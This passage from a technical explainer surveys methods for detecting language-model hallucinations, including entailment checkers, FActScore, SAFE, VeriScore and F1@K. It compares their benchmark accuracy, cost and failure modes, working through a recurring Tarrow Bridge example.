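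In the second method, GPT-4 summarises a passage from a real document in one sentence, and a program deletes the passage's sentences one at a time to see which facts lose their support. The two methods produced only 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI and trained three small models, the best of which has 770 million parameters.

To test them, they built LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of about 13,000 test claims from ten datasets. Each claim comes with a document and a human label, and most of the claims come from language models. A checker must use the same cut-off for all ten datasets. The results from 2024 include the cost of checking the whole test set:

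| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| SummaC | 67.9% | $0.85 |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. Splitting claims into atomic facts before checking them changed scores only slightly, raising GPT-4's by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1 but lowering MiniCheck's by 1.4. It also required two to four times as many checks.

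This ranking dates from early 2024, and much stronger language models have since replaced the ones in the table. The benchmark has also changed. Its website, LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, now lists 11 datasets, so averages from 2024 are not directly comparable with newer ones.

A balanced accuracy of 75% can also produce many false alarms when most claims are supported. If 10% of claims are unsupported, and a checker correctly classifies 75% of supported claims and 75% of unsupported ones, it will flag 30% of all claims as unsupported.

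### Subtracting the evidence of contradiction

A recent method, HallDetect, uses the contradiction probability as well. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, designed it to run on a single consumer graphics card. A small language model copies out the claims in a response. A program divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping chunks, and an entailment model compares every claim with every chunk. The score of a claim c is

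score(c) = maxₖ P(entailment | k, c) − maxₖ P(contradiction | k, c),

where k runs over the chunks. The two maxima can come from different chunks. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole response. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the claim scores, subtracts it from 1, and flags the response if the result is at least 0.5.

Suppose the contradiction probability for the Tarrow Bridge's false opening date is 0.97. The date then scores 0.02 − 0.97 = −0.95, so the response fails, whereas it passed under SummaC's average over the four facts.

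HallDetect uses a language model to extract claims and an entailment model to check them. On one set of news summaries, its F1 for finding hallucinated summaries was between 0.734 and 0.771, depending on which language model extracted the claims. The same entailment model scored 0.638 when it compared the whole summary with the whole source. HallDetect caught at least 96% of the hallucinated summaries, while the whole-text check caught 52%. HallDetect's precision was lower, at 0.58 to 0.64, compared with 0.83 for the whole-text check.

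According to *TRUE*, about 52% of the summaries in this dataset are inconsistent with their source, so a program that flagged every summary would have an F1 of about 0.68. HallDetect does slightly better than this baseline, and the whole-text check does worse. On summaries of dialogue, HallDetect's F1 was at most 0.362, and nearly four out of five flags were false alarms.

Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, a comparison they call the most important next experiment. They also did not test splitting the response and dividing the source separately, so it is unclear which of the two raised recall. It is also unclear whether subtracting the contradiction probability helps. When Glover and colleagues tried a similar subtraction on pairs of sentences, balanced accuracy fell from 75.1% to 69.0%.

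### Long sources and scattered support

In *TRUE*, the three best methods all became less accurate when the source was longer than 200 tokens. The large entailment model and Q² still had an AUROC above 0.825 on sources over 500 tokens, but many real documents are much longer.

*Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) tested entailment scores on summaries of long documents. One method split the source into chunks that fit the entailment model and averaged the chunk scores. Its AUROC was 0.50 for chemistry papers, the same as guessing, and 0.37 for meeting transcripts, which is worse than guessing. Averaging works poorly here because a claim clearly supported by one chunk still gets low scores from all the others. Taking the maximum score avoids this problem, but each extra chunk adds another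 chance of a false match.

Support for a single claim can also be spread across the source. Zhang and colleagues estimated from shared words that 18% to 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combine material from more than one source sentence. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences did not fit within a five-sentence window. Checking the length of the Tarrow Bridge takes two source sentences, because the second calls the bridge only "it". The invented score of 0.97 for that fact assumes that the entailment model links "it" to the bridge. Oukelmoun and colleagues say HallDetect's main bottleneck is pronouns separated from what they refer to, because these can look like contradictions.

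Tang and colleagues give an example from an interview about airlines. One speaker reports that airlines see both weather and labour problems as beyond their control. Another replies, "Weather, I understand", but rejects the excuse about labour. A summary saying that experts disagree with the airlines on both points is wrong about the weather, and a checker can detect the error only by combining the two remarks.

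InFusE, Zhang and colleagues' method, builds a premise of variable length. It ranks the source sentences by how strongly they relate to the claim and adds them one at a time until the neutral probability stops falling. Its AUROC averaged 0.658 over seven groups of summaries, compared with 0.638 for SummaC and 0.587 for averaging over chunks. On chemistry papers and meeting transcripts, its AUROC stayed between 0.52 and 0.59, even in a version that also split the summary sentences.

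### Shared words, names and numbers

Entailment models can give a sentence a high score because it shares words with the source, even when the source doesn't support it. Falke and colleagues give the example of an article about a house that was built for a former Australian prime minister and opened for inspection a day after his death. One summary stated that the house "was built for inspection". All five of their entailment models gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%, and four of the five scored it above a correct alternative.

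Newer models are better at telling apart sentences that use similar words but differ in meaning, though they still make mistakes. *TRUE* includes a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, for example because two names are swapped. On this dataset, token F1 had an AUROC of 0.511, while the large entailment model had 0.864. Zhang and colleagues still found unfaithful sentences with scores close to 1, most of which differed from the source in only a few words or in word order.

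Entailment models can give the wrong score when a name or number changes slightly. When a source gave the height of a mountain range as "about 2,000 ft", AlignScore gave a claim 0.98 if the height was written "2,000 ft" but 0.02 if it was written "2000 ft". It also gave 0.97 to a claim that misspelled Marie Louise, Napoleon's wife, as "Mari Louze".

Wang and colleagues, who found these errors, added training examples in which a language model had either rephrased a number ("100" as "one hundred") or changed it ("100" to "101"). They also altered names. The retrained model gave 0.86 to "2000 ft" and 0.44 to "Mari Louze". Testing an entailment model on correct and altered dates, in the formats that the outputs use, would show whether its score can be relied on to catch a wrong date like 1913.

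### Unfamiliar kinds of text

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores on meeting transcripts and chemistry papers to vocabulary and genre. Length alone doesn't explain the poor results on the transcripts, which averaged about 1,100 tokens. The chunk-averaging method that failed on them had an AUROC of 0.79 on government reports averaging about 2,000 tokens.

A checker trained on one kind of error can also fail on others. When Laban and colleagues ran FactCC, its balanced accuracy was 75.9% on its own test set and 57.6% on single-sentence BBC news summaries, which reword their sources much more freely. FactCC was trained on sentences with one altered detail, which don't resemble summaries that invent something new.

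Benchmark results average over such differences. MiniCheck averages 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, but it scores 86.2% on its best dataset and 59.0% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions that experts wrote. GPT-4 scores only 59.2% on ExpertQA, so MiniCheck's small size does not explain its low score there. Evaluators whose outputs resemble those answers should expect a score much closer to 59% than to the average.

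### When neutral counts as false

Most checkers merge contradiction and neutral into a single class, "unsupported". That suits a measure of faithfulness, but the resulting rate is not the share of false statements, because an unsupported claim like the one about trains may be true.

The problem is worse in conversation, where people say many things that no source could support. In one *TRUE* example, a chatbot correctly reported the evidence for a therapy and added, "so I'm going to try that for now". SummaC and the large entailment model both marked the response inconsistent, probably because of that remark. Similar personal statements accounted for 10 of the 62 dialogue errors that Honovich and colleagues examined.

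Entailment models don't always distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones, though reporting the two separately would help. Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate HallDetect with a response that invents underground parking at new railway stations. The source never mentions parking, so the claim should be neutral. In their illustrative figures, a sentence about unchanged bus routes is given a 0.21 probability of contradicting the claim, while the best support is 0.06. The claim scores −0.15, and HallDetect applies its rule for contradictions even though nothing in the source contradicts the claim.

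## How does atomic-fact checking score a long answer?

In atomic-fact checking, a program splits the response into short facts, looks for evidence on each one and calculates the proportion that the evidence supports. An entailment score for the whole response may not show that half of it is sound, but this proportion does. The method needs neither a reference answer nor a source supplied with the question, so it suits open requests such as "Tell me a bio of Marie Curie".

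The best-known version is FActScore, which Min and colleagues developed on model-written biographies. They scored facts instead of sentences because one sentence often contains both true and false claims. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported facts.

### The definition of FActScore

Let A(y) be the list of atomic facts in a response y, and let C be the knowledge source, such as Wikipedia. The score of the response is its factual precision:

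f(y) = (number of facts in A(y) that C supports) / |A(y)|.

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it responded to. Abstentions drop out of the average.

With the two-sentence source as C, the response about the Tarrow Bridge scores 2/4 = 0.5. The wrong date, which the source contradicts, lowers the score as much as the claim about trains, which the source doesn't mention.

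Every response has equal weight in the average, however many facts it contains. If the same model gave a second response with a single supported fact, its FActScore would be (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, even though the source supports only three of the five facts in the two responses.

The definition rests on three assumptions:

- Nobody can reasonably dispute whether C supports a fact.
- All facts are equally important.
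- The texts in C do not conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come close to meeting these conditions, but there are exceptions. One model called the actor Chadwick Boseman a producer, which is debatable because he produced a single music video. Wikipedia also gave two different years for the start of an Australian ambassador's posting. The least realistic assumption is that all facts are equally important, since a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong minor film credit.

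FActScore also does not penalize a response for what it leaves out. If the Tarrow response had given only the designer and the length, it would have scored 1. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of abstentions and the average number of facts alongside the score.

### The human study of 2023

Min and colleagues had human annotators calculate the score before automating it. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the very obscure, and asked three systems for a biography of each. Two were OpenAI models, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and the third, PerplexityAI, combined a language model with a search engine. InstructGPT split the biographies into facts, and annotators corrected the lists. Other annotators, recruited for their fact-checking experience, marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant.

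| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |

If both annotators used the three labels at the overall rates, their agreement corresponds to kappas of about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. Agreement was lowest for the system with the fewest clear errors.

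These scores are for systems from early 2023 and are weak evidence about current models, but the study shows how much the score depends on the test. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning.

Irrelevant facts also lower the score. PerplexityAI produced many of them by copying search results that had little to do with the person. Without these facts, its score would have been about 85%.

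Some facts that Wikipedia did not support were true. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 such facts, which ChatGPT had stated about obscure people, and found support for three.

### The automatic version

The automatic version works as follows:

1. Split the biography into sentences and have InstructGPT break each one into facts.
2. For each fact, retrieve the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia page.
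3. Give a language model the passages and the fact, and ask "True or False?"
4. Calculate the share of facts marked true, then average over the responses.

One variant adds a "nonparametric" check. It hides each word of the fact in turn, and a second model uses a body of text to estimate how likely that word is. The fact counts as supported only if the average likelihood is high enough and the language model also accepts it. This helps when a language model relies on a stereotype. Several checkers accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, but the nonparametric check rejected it based on a passage that calls him Canadian.

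According to the paper's abstract, the automatic score has an error rate below 2%. "Error rate" here means the gap in percentage points between the automatic and human scores, not the share of facts labeled incorrectly. The table gives each estimator's score, with the gap in brackets.

| Estimator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
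| LLaMA with retrieval | 56.6 (14.1) | 75.4 (17.1) | 71.6 (0.1) |
| LLaMA with retrieval and nonparametric check | 41.1 (1.4) | 58.7 (0.4) | 61.6 (9.9) |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6 (5.1) | 65.1 (6.8) | 72.3 (0.8) |
| Coin toss for each fact | 50.0 (7.5) | 50.0 (8.3) | 50.0 (21.5) |

No single estimator keeps its error below 2 points for all three systems. The claim holds only if the evaluator uses one estimator for InstructGPT and ChatGPT and a different one for PerplexityAI. To choose between them, the evaluator would need the human scores that the estimator is supposed to replace.

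The total is a weak test of an estimator. A coin toss uses no information about any fact, yet when scoring InstructGPT and ChatGPT it is at most 2.4 points less accurate than ChatGPT with retrieval. It does fail to rank the systems, whereas both recommended estimators (the last two above the coin toss) rank them correctly.

### Why a worse fact-checker can give a better total

ChatGPT with retrieval judged individual facts better than LLaMA with the nonparametric check. Its F1 for finding unsupported facts was 0.875, 0.802 and 0.658 on the three systems, compared with 0.832, 0.705 and 0.533 for LLaMA. But LLaMA estimated the overall score more accurately for two of the three systems.

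A checker that makes more mistakes can give a more accurate overall score, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel, as they did when GPT-5-mini judged general-knowledge answers. Suppose Wikipedia supports 60 of 100 facts. Checker A accepts all 60 but also accepts 8 unsupported facts, so it makes 8 mistakes and gives a score of 68%. Checker B wrongly accepts 15 facts and wrongly rejects 15 others, so it makes 30 mistakes but gives the correct score of 60%.

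In general, let s be the true share of supported facts, u the share of supported facts that a checker rejects, and v the share of unsupported facts that it accepts. Then

reported score − s = (1 − s)v − su.

The two kinds of mistake cancel only when (1 − s)v = su, which depends on s, the share of facts that are supported. Checker B rejects 15 of 60 supported facts (u = 0.25) and accepts 15 of 40 unsupported ones (v = 0.375), so its mistakes cancel when s = 0.6. For a better model with 90% supported facts, checker B reports about 71%, which is 19 points too low, while checker A reports 92%.

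The real estimators follow this pattern. ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, so its error was smallest for PerplexityAI, which had the fewest of them. The errors of LLaMA with the nonparametric check balanced out on the two weaker systems, but it scored PerplexityAI almost 10 points too low. An estimator validated on weak models can therefore overstate the hallucination rate of a strong one.

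### Replacing the closed models

The original pipeline relies on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, closed commercial models that OpenAI can change or withdraw. Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt it in *OpenFActScore* so that any openly available model can extract the facts or check them. They chose Olmo for extraction and Gemma for checking.

They tested the steps separately. For checking, they used the facts and human labels from the 2023 study. Gemma's scores were off by 6.3, 1.7 and 4.2 points, so its total error was about the same as the original estimators'. Olmo accepted far too many facts and scored InstructGPT at 67.1% instead of 42.5%. For extraction, they used BERTScore to measure how closely each model's facts matched the human-corrected ones, but BERTScore barely changes when a single year is wrong.

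They then ran the full pipeline on biographies that Min and colleagues had already scored automatically. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | FActScore, ChatGPT as checker | FActScore, LLaMA and nonparametric check | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
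| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

OpenFActScore's results have a correlation above 0.99 with those of each original version, and the order of the ten models is the same except that GPT-4 and ChatGPT swap places in the middle column. But correlation ignores differences in level, and the share of unsupported facts in GPT-4's biographies is 27%, 40% or 50%, depending on the estimator. Nobody labelled these biographies by hand, so it is unclear which figure is closest to the truth. The scores are therefore good evidence of which model is more accurate, but they are a poor guide to how often any of them hallucinates.

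### SAFE and web search

FActScore checks facts against a Wikipedia page chosen in advance. Most questions have no such page, so in 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind replaced Wikipedia with web search in a method called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). They tested models on LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote to elicit long, factual responses on 38 topics.

SAFE checks facts by web search, so each fact must make sense by itself. A language model first rewrites every extracted fact to replace vague references, for example changing "It is 412 metres long" to "The Tarrow Bridge is 412 metres long". The model then discards facts that are irrelevant to the question, searches Google for evidence on the rest and decides from the results whether each fact is supported.

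The relevance check is meant to keep irrelevant facts from affecting the score, but it also removes relevant ones. When Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024, *VERISCORE*) ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, the check removed 11% of the 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant.

DailyAI reports that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of facts, was right in 76% of the disagreements and cost a twentieth as much as the annotators. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that the test covered roughly 16,000 facts and describes a debate over the researchers' use of the word "superhuman". If the 76% holds for all disagreements, SAFE was right and the annotators wrong on about 21% of facts, and the reverse on about 7%.

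That comparison favours SAFE because SAFE could search the whole web, while the annotators had labelled the facts against Wikipedia. Some of its wins may come from facts that are true but missing from Wikipedia, like the three that Min and colleagues found, rather than from better judgement. As Song and colleagues point out, the validation used only FActScore's biographies, so it gives little evidence of how well SAFE works on other subjects.

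The choice of evidence may matter less for total counts of facts. *FactAlign* (2024) searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money, and its counts of supported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93. The correlation was lower, at 0.82, for unsupported facts, which are the ones that matter for hallucination.

### Adding recall with F1@K

SAFE's developers also wanted a score that a model could not raise by saying very little. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer should contain, so they chose a number K and treated K supported facts as complete. With S supported facts among N extracted ones:

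- Precision: P = S/N
- Recall: R = min(S/K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

The Tarrow response has S = 2 and N = 4, so P is 0.5. At K = 4, R is also 0.5 and F1@K is 0.5. At K = 8, R falls to 0.25 and F1@K to 0.33, even though the response and its share of unsupported facts are unchanged.

The choice of K can change published scores substantially. In results that Bang and colleagues cite from LongFact, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5, because its responses contained fewer facts. A low F1@K can therefore mean that a model hallucinates or that it writes briefly, so an evaluator who wants a hallucination rate should look at precision separately.

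F1@K also rewards guessing. For a response with fewer than K supported facts, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K). Adding a claim raises the expected score if the chance that the evidence supports it is more than half the current score. For the Tarrow response at K = 8, that threshold is one in six. Under factual precision, the threshold is 50%, the response's current precision.

Researchers also set K in different ways. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' responses in a given domain, so adding a few verbose models can lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead. Two F1@K scores are comparable only if K is the same.

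### VeriScore and claims that evidence can settle

FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in a response, including advice, opinions and metaphors. No search result can support "I am 1000% better", so such statements lower the score even though they aren't hallucinations. Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims, which they define as claims that describe a single event or state, with any details of time, place or identity needed to specify it.

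VeriScore's extraction model receives one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it, one after it, and the question if there is one. This context lets the model replace "it" with "the Tarrow Bridge" as it writes the claim, so VeriScore doesn't need SAFE's separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses the claim as a Google query, and another model compares the claim with up to ten results.

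Three annotators compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the claims the annotators disliked, was left out to save time and money. The result supports VeriScore's extraction step but doesn't compare the two complete methods.

The annotators also checked 320 extracted claims against the search results. They agreed unanimously on 82% of the 50 claims that all three labelled. The search results supported 55% of claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported".

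So most of its unsupported claims are not known to be false. For 15 of the unresolved claims, Song and colleagues read the full web pages and searched again. They confirmed one claim, found weak evidence against another and could not settle the other 13. Some claims were too vague to check, such as one about an unnamed group of archaeologists who found Roman weapons on a summer afternoon. At a precision of 55% in this setting, the share of false claims could be anywhere from about 3% to 45%.

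Scores also vary with the kind of question. GPT-4o's VeriScore was 86.7 on LongFact and 56.7 on biographies. Response length also affects the score. Of two versions of GPT-3.5, one averaged about 9 sentences per response and scored 43.5 overall, and the other averaged 16 and scored 56.0.

### What claim-level checking costs

The number of model calls grows with the number of sentences and claims. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts the steps for a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriScore makes 14 calls to extract the claims, runs 23 searches, and makes 23 more calls to check the claims. These 60 operations take about 100 seconds.

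With commercial models, automated checking can cost almost as much as human checking. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to score 400 GPT-4o responses, or about $2.60 each, while human checking in the 2023 study cost about $4 per biography. The GPT-4o responses were much longer than the biographies, so the saving per claim was greater than the saving per response. Song and colleagues also trained small open models to do both steps without the fees.

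Much of the delay comes from running the steps one after another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, timed FActScore and VeriScore because they wanted a score fast enough to use as a training reward. With the steps run in sequence, FActScore took 198 seconds per response and VeriScore took 235. With the steps run in parallel, each took about 11 seconds. The cost doesn't fall, because the number of searches stays the same.

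VeriFastScore reduces the work by having one small model list and label the claims in a single pass. It searches with each sentence of the response as a query, then gives the model all the results and the whole response. Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model on VeriScore's output. They report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, but their average times, 23.0 seconds against 104.4, work out to a factor of 4.5.

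VeriFastScore, the faster method, reproduces VeriScore's overall scores better than its verdicts on individual claims. It found 66% of VeriScore's claims and gave them the same label, found another 18% but labelled them differently, and missed 15%. The correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.80 for single responses and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 models. These figures measure only agreement with VeriScore, so they can't show whether VeriFastScore also learned VeriScore's mistakes.

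Its F1@K is not interchangeable with VeriScore's either. The published formula calculates recall from all extracted claims, not just the supported ones. Under that formula, the Tarrow response scores 0.5 at K = 8 instead of 0.33, because its two unsupported claims count towards recall.

### Checking whole sentences where possible

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of language model calls by splitting only complicated sentences. Its program lists the people, things, dates and other entities in a sentence and notes which pairs the sentence links. If all the entities are connected and none are more than three links apart, a language model checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise, the model checks each link separately. If the evidence is not enough to judge a link, the program writes a more specific claim and searches again.

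The first sentence of the Tarrow response links the bridge to its designer, Ada Finch, and to the year 1913. Because this structure is simple, ElementCheck would check the sentence as a whole and label it refuted. The response would get no credit for naming the correct designer, a loss of detail that FActScore was meant to avoid.

Wang and colleagues compared the cost of several methods on 380 long responses, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. FastFact, a 2025 method, minimizes searches by relying on the model's own knowledge where it can. The table gives averages per response.

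| Method | Claims or sentences checked | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94 | 125 | 94 |
| VeriScore | 34 | 45 | 34 |
| ElementCheck | 18 | 26 | 21 |
| FastFact | 17 | 23 | 5 (page retrievals) |

On 2,468 sentences that all three of the cheaper methods had covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore separated supported from unsupported sentences about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 73.8% and 74.4%. FastFact scored 65.1%. When the task also included distinguishing refuted sentences from those without enough evidence, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%.

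The second search accounts for much of ElementCheck's accuracy. When every sentence was eligible for one, it raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%. The rule based on links mainly saves work. It cut the share of sentences that needed a second search from 59% to 21% with no loss of balanced accuracy. The exact rule matters little, since picking the same number of sentences for closer checking by length, by number of entities or at random gave a balanced accuracy within one point.

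With the rule in place, ElementCheck caught 56% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged 13% of supported ones. Those rates and its overall accuracy imply that about 19% of the sentences were unsupported and that ElementCheck flagged about 22%. These two percentages are close, even though about half of the flagged sentences were supported and ElementCheck missed nearly half of the unsupported ones.

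## Where does splitting an answer into atomic facts go wrong?

Before an atomic-fact checker can look for evidence, a language model has to split the response into a list of facts. If the list leaves out a claim, changes one or drops context that a claim depends on, even a perfect fact-checker will return the wrong score.

### Missed and altered claims

If the extraction model misses the false claim about trains, the program never checks it, and the Tarrow response's score rises from 2/4 to 2/3.

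Two recent audits found few mistakes of this kind. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 responses they came from. The extraction model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, misstated one claim and missed three. Another 13 claims were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text.

In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) built a checker for answers to veterinary questions and examined how it split 120 short passages into lists of claims. They found problems in 11 lists, most of them minor, such as a slight shift in meaning or a claim that needed further splitting. None of the lists contained an invented claim or omitted a claim made in the passage. When they corrected the 11 lists by hand and reran the checker, the scores of those passages changed by an average of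 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Both teams audited their own extraction step, and the samples are small. But their findings are compatible with evidence that the choice of extraction method changes the score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) used several methods to split the same biographies into claims, with 500 biographies from each of 12 language models. The table shows averages for four methods. A language model judged whether each claim followed from its original sentence.

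| Extraction method | Claims per biography | Claims that follow from the sentence | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that splits coarsely | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0 |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3 |
| Prompt that splits very finely | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0 |
| Grammar parser | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1 |

Poor extraction can change how models rank. The parser turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil" and a sentence about John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". GPT-4 scored lower than ChatGPT when the parser extracted the facts, but it ranked first with every extraction prompt.

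The prompts gave similar averages, but GPT-4's score still ranged from 51.1 to 56.1 depending on the prompt, even though nearly all the claims were faithful to the text. This is possible because an audit asks only whether each claim matches the response, and many different lists can pass. Here are three for the Tarrow response:

- Its two sentences, unsplit: 0/2.
- The four facts used so far: 2/4.
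- Those four facts plus "The Tarrow Bridge has a designer" and "The Tarrow Bridge has opened": 4/6.

Every claim in the three lists follows from the response, yet the score ranges from 0 to 0.67. People and models also split text differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators extracted different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT extracted more in 48 of those.

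The effect is large in real responses too. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, 72.3% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were correct, but only 46.2% of the sentences were, because a single error makes a sentence wrong. A small part of the gap may come from subjective statements, which they removed from the claims but not from the sentences. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same method extracted the claims.

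Automatic tests can detect extraction errors. Wanner and colleagues recommend asking a language model whether the original sentence supports each claim and deleting any claim that fails. *DecMetrics* (2025) joins the extracted claims and uses an entailment model to estimate whether they imply the original text. For example, if the claim about trains is missing, the other three can't imply the whole Tarrow response.

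Deleting unsupported claims raised the average FActScore with the original prompt from 35.3 to 38.0. ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2 to 59.9, although the filter removed only about 2% of its claims. Refusals probably explain most of that jump. In some responses, the model said it had no information about the person, and the extraction model had also turned these into claims. Since every response has equal weight in the average, removing a few refusals can change the score considerably.

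These tests detect additions and omissions, but all three Tarrow lists would pass both tests, so they don't establish how finely an evaluator should split a response.

### How small a fact should be

Splitting an answer into short claims makes each one easier to check, but it also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) measured both effects by using checkers to judge whether a whole text was supported, with and without splitting it. The table gives balanced accuracy for single claims from Wikipedia and for ChatGPT's responses to general-knowledge questions. The MiniCheck model in the table has 7 billion parameters.

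| Text and checker | Unsplit | Split by VeriScore's method | Split by FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT responses, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT responses, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. The results in the table only loosely fit that conclusion, since VeriScore's method lowered AlignScore's accuracy and slightly raised GPT-4o-mini's. Splitting hurt most clearly when MiniCheck checked short claims, which it already handled well, and when GPT-4o-mini checked responses that had been split very finely.

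Splitting an answer into many claims can hurt because each claim gives the checker another chance to make an error. Suppose a response passes only if all its claims pass, and the checker correctly accepts 95% of supported claims. If its errors are independent, a fully supported response with nine claims passes only 0.95⁹ = 63% of the time. Hu and colleagues used a less strict rule, the harmonic mean of the claim scores, but one very low score still lowers it sharply. Factual precision is less sensitive, because one wrong verdict among nine changes it by only a ninth.

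When GPT-4o looked for errors in a list of claims and then revised the list, accuracy with FActScore's method rose from 57.9% to 67.0% on the ChatGPT responses, slightly above the result without splitting. On political claims, accuracy rose by only half a point.

Another approach is to fit the size of the claims to the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers do not perform best on claims as small as FActScore's, and trained a small model to decide when to split. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) later compared that method with FActScore's prompt and a newly trained extraction model. The 2025 method produced only 1.7 claims per text on average, FActScore's prompt produced 22.9, and the new model produced 8.1. The new model's average F1 was 71.8%, compared with about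 66% for each of the other two. The methods used different language models, so the number of claims may not be the only reason for the difference in F1.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped only when each small claim came with its own evidence. When the checker received the same evidence for every claim, splitting sometimes lowered accuracy.

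### Pronouns and people with the same name

A claim can be faithful to the response but impossible to check by itself. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize. The second claim extracted from it is "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921," and someone searching for evidence with only that claim can't tell who "he" is.

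Their program first checks whether every name in the sentence appears in the list of claims. The Einstein list passes because the first claim includes his name. A separate check on each claim finds the pronoun, and a rule replaces it with the name. A language model can also make such repairs, but Tran and colleagues warn that it may join other claims together, so they allow it only one attempt.

Names don't always solve the problem, because two people can share one. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley and gave it search results from Wikipedia, which has pages on a swimmer and an American football figure with that name. The model combined them into one man, with the swimmer's birth year (1936) and the football figure's death year (1970). Wikipedia supports each fact separately, so the biography gets a perfect FActScore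 even though it describes someone who never existed.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, works as follows:

1. Split the biography into atomic facts.
2. Group the facts that a reader without background knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. For each group, find the Wikipedia page that fits best.
4. Check every fact in the group against that page alone.
5. Calculate the share of all facts that pass.

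If the best match for the Hanley biography is the swimmer's page, the claim of a death in 1970 now counts as unsupported. A response that clearly describes two different people forms two groups, so its score does not drop.

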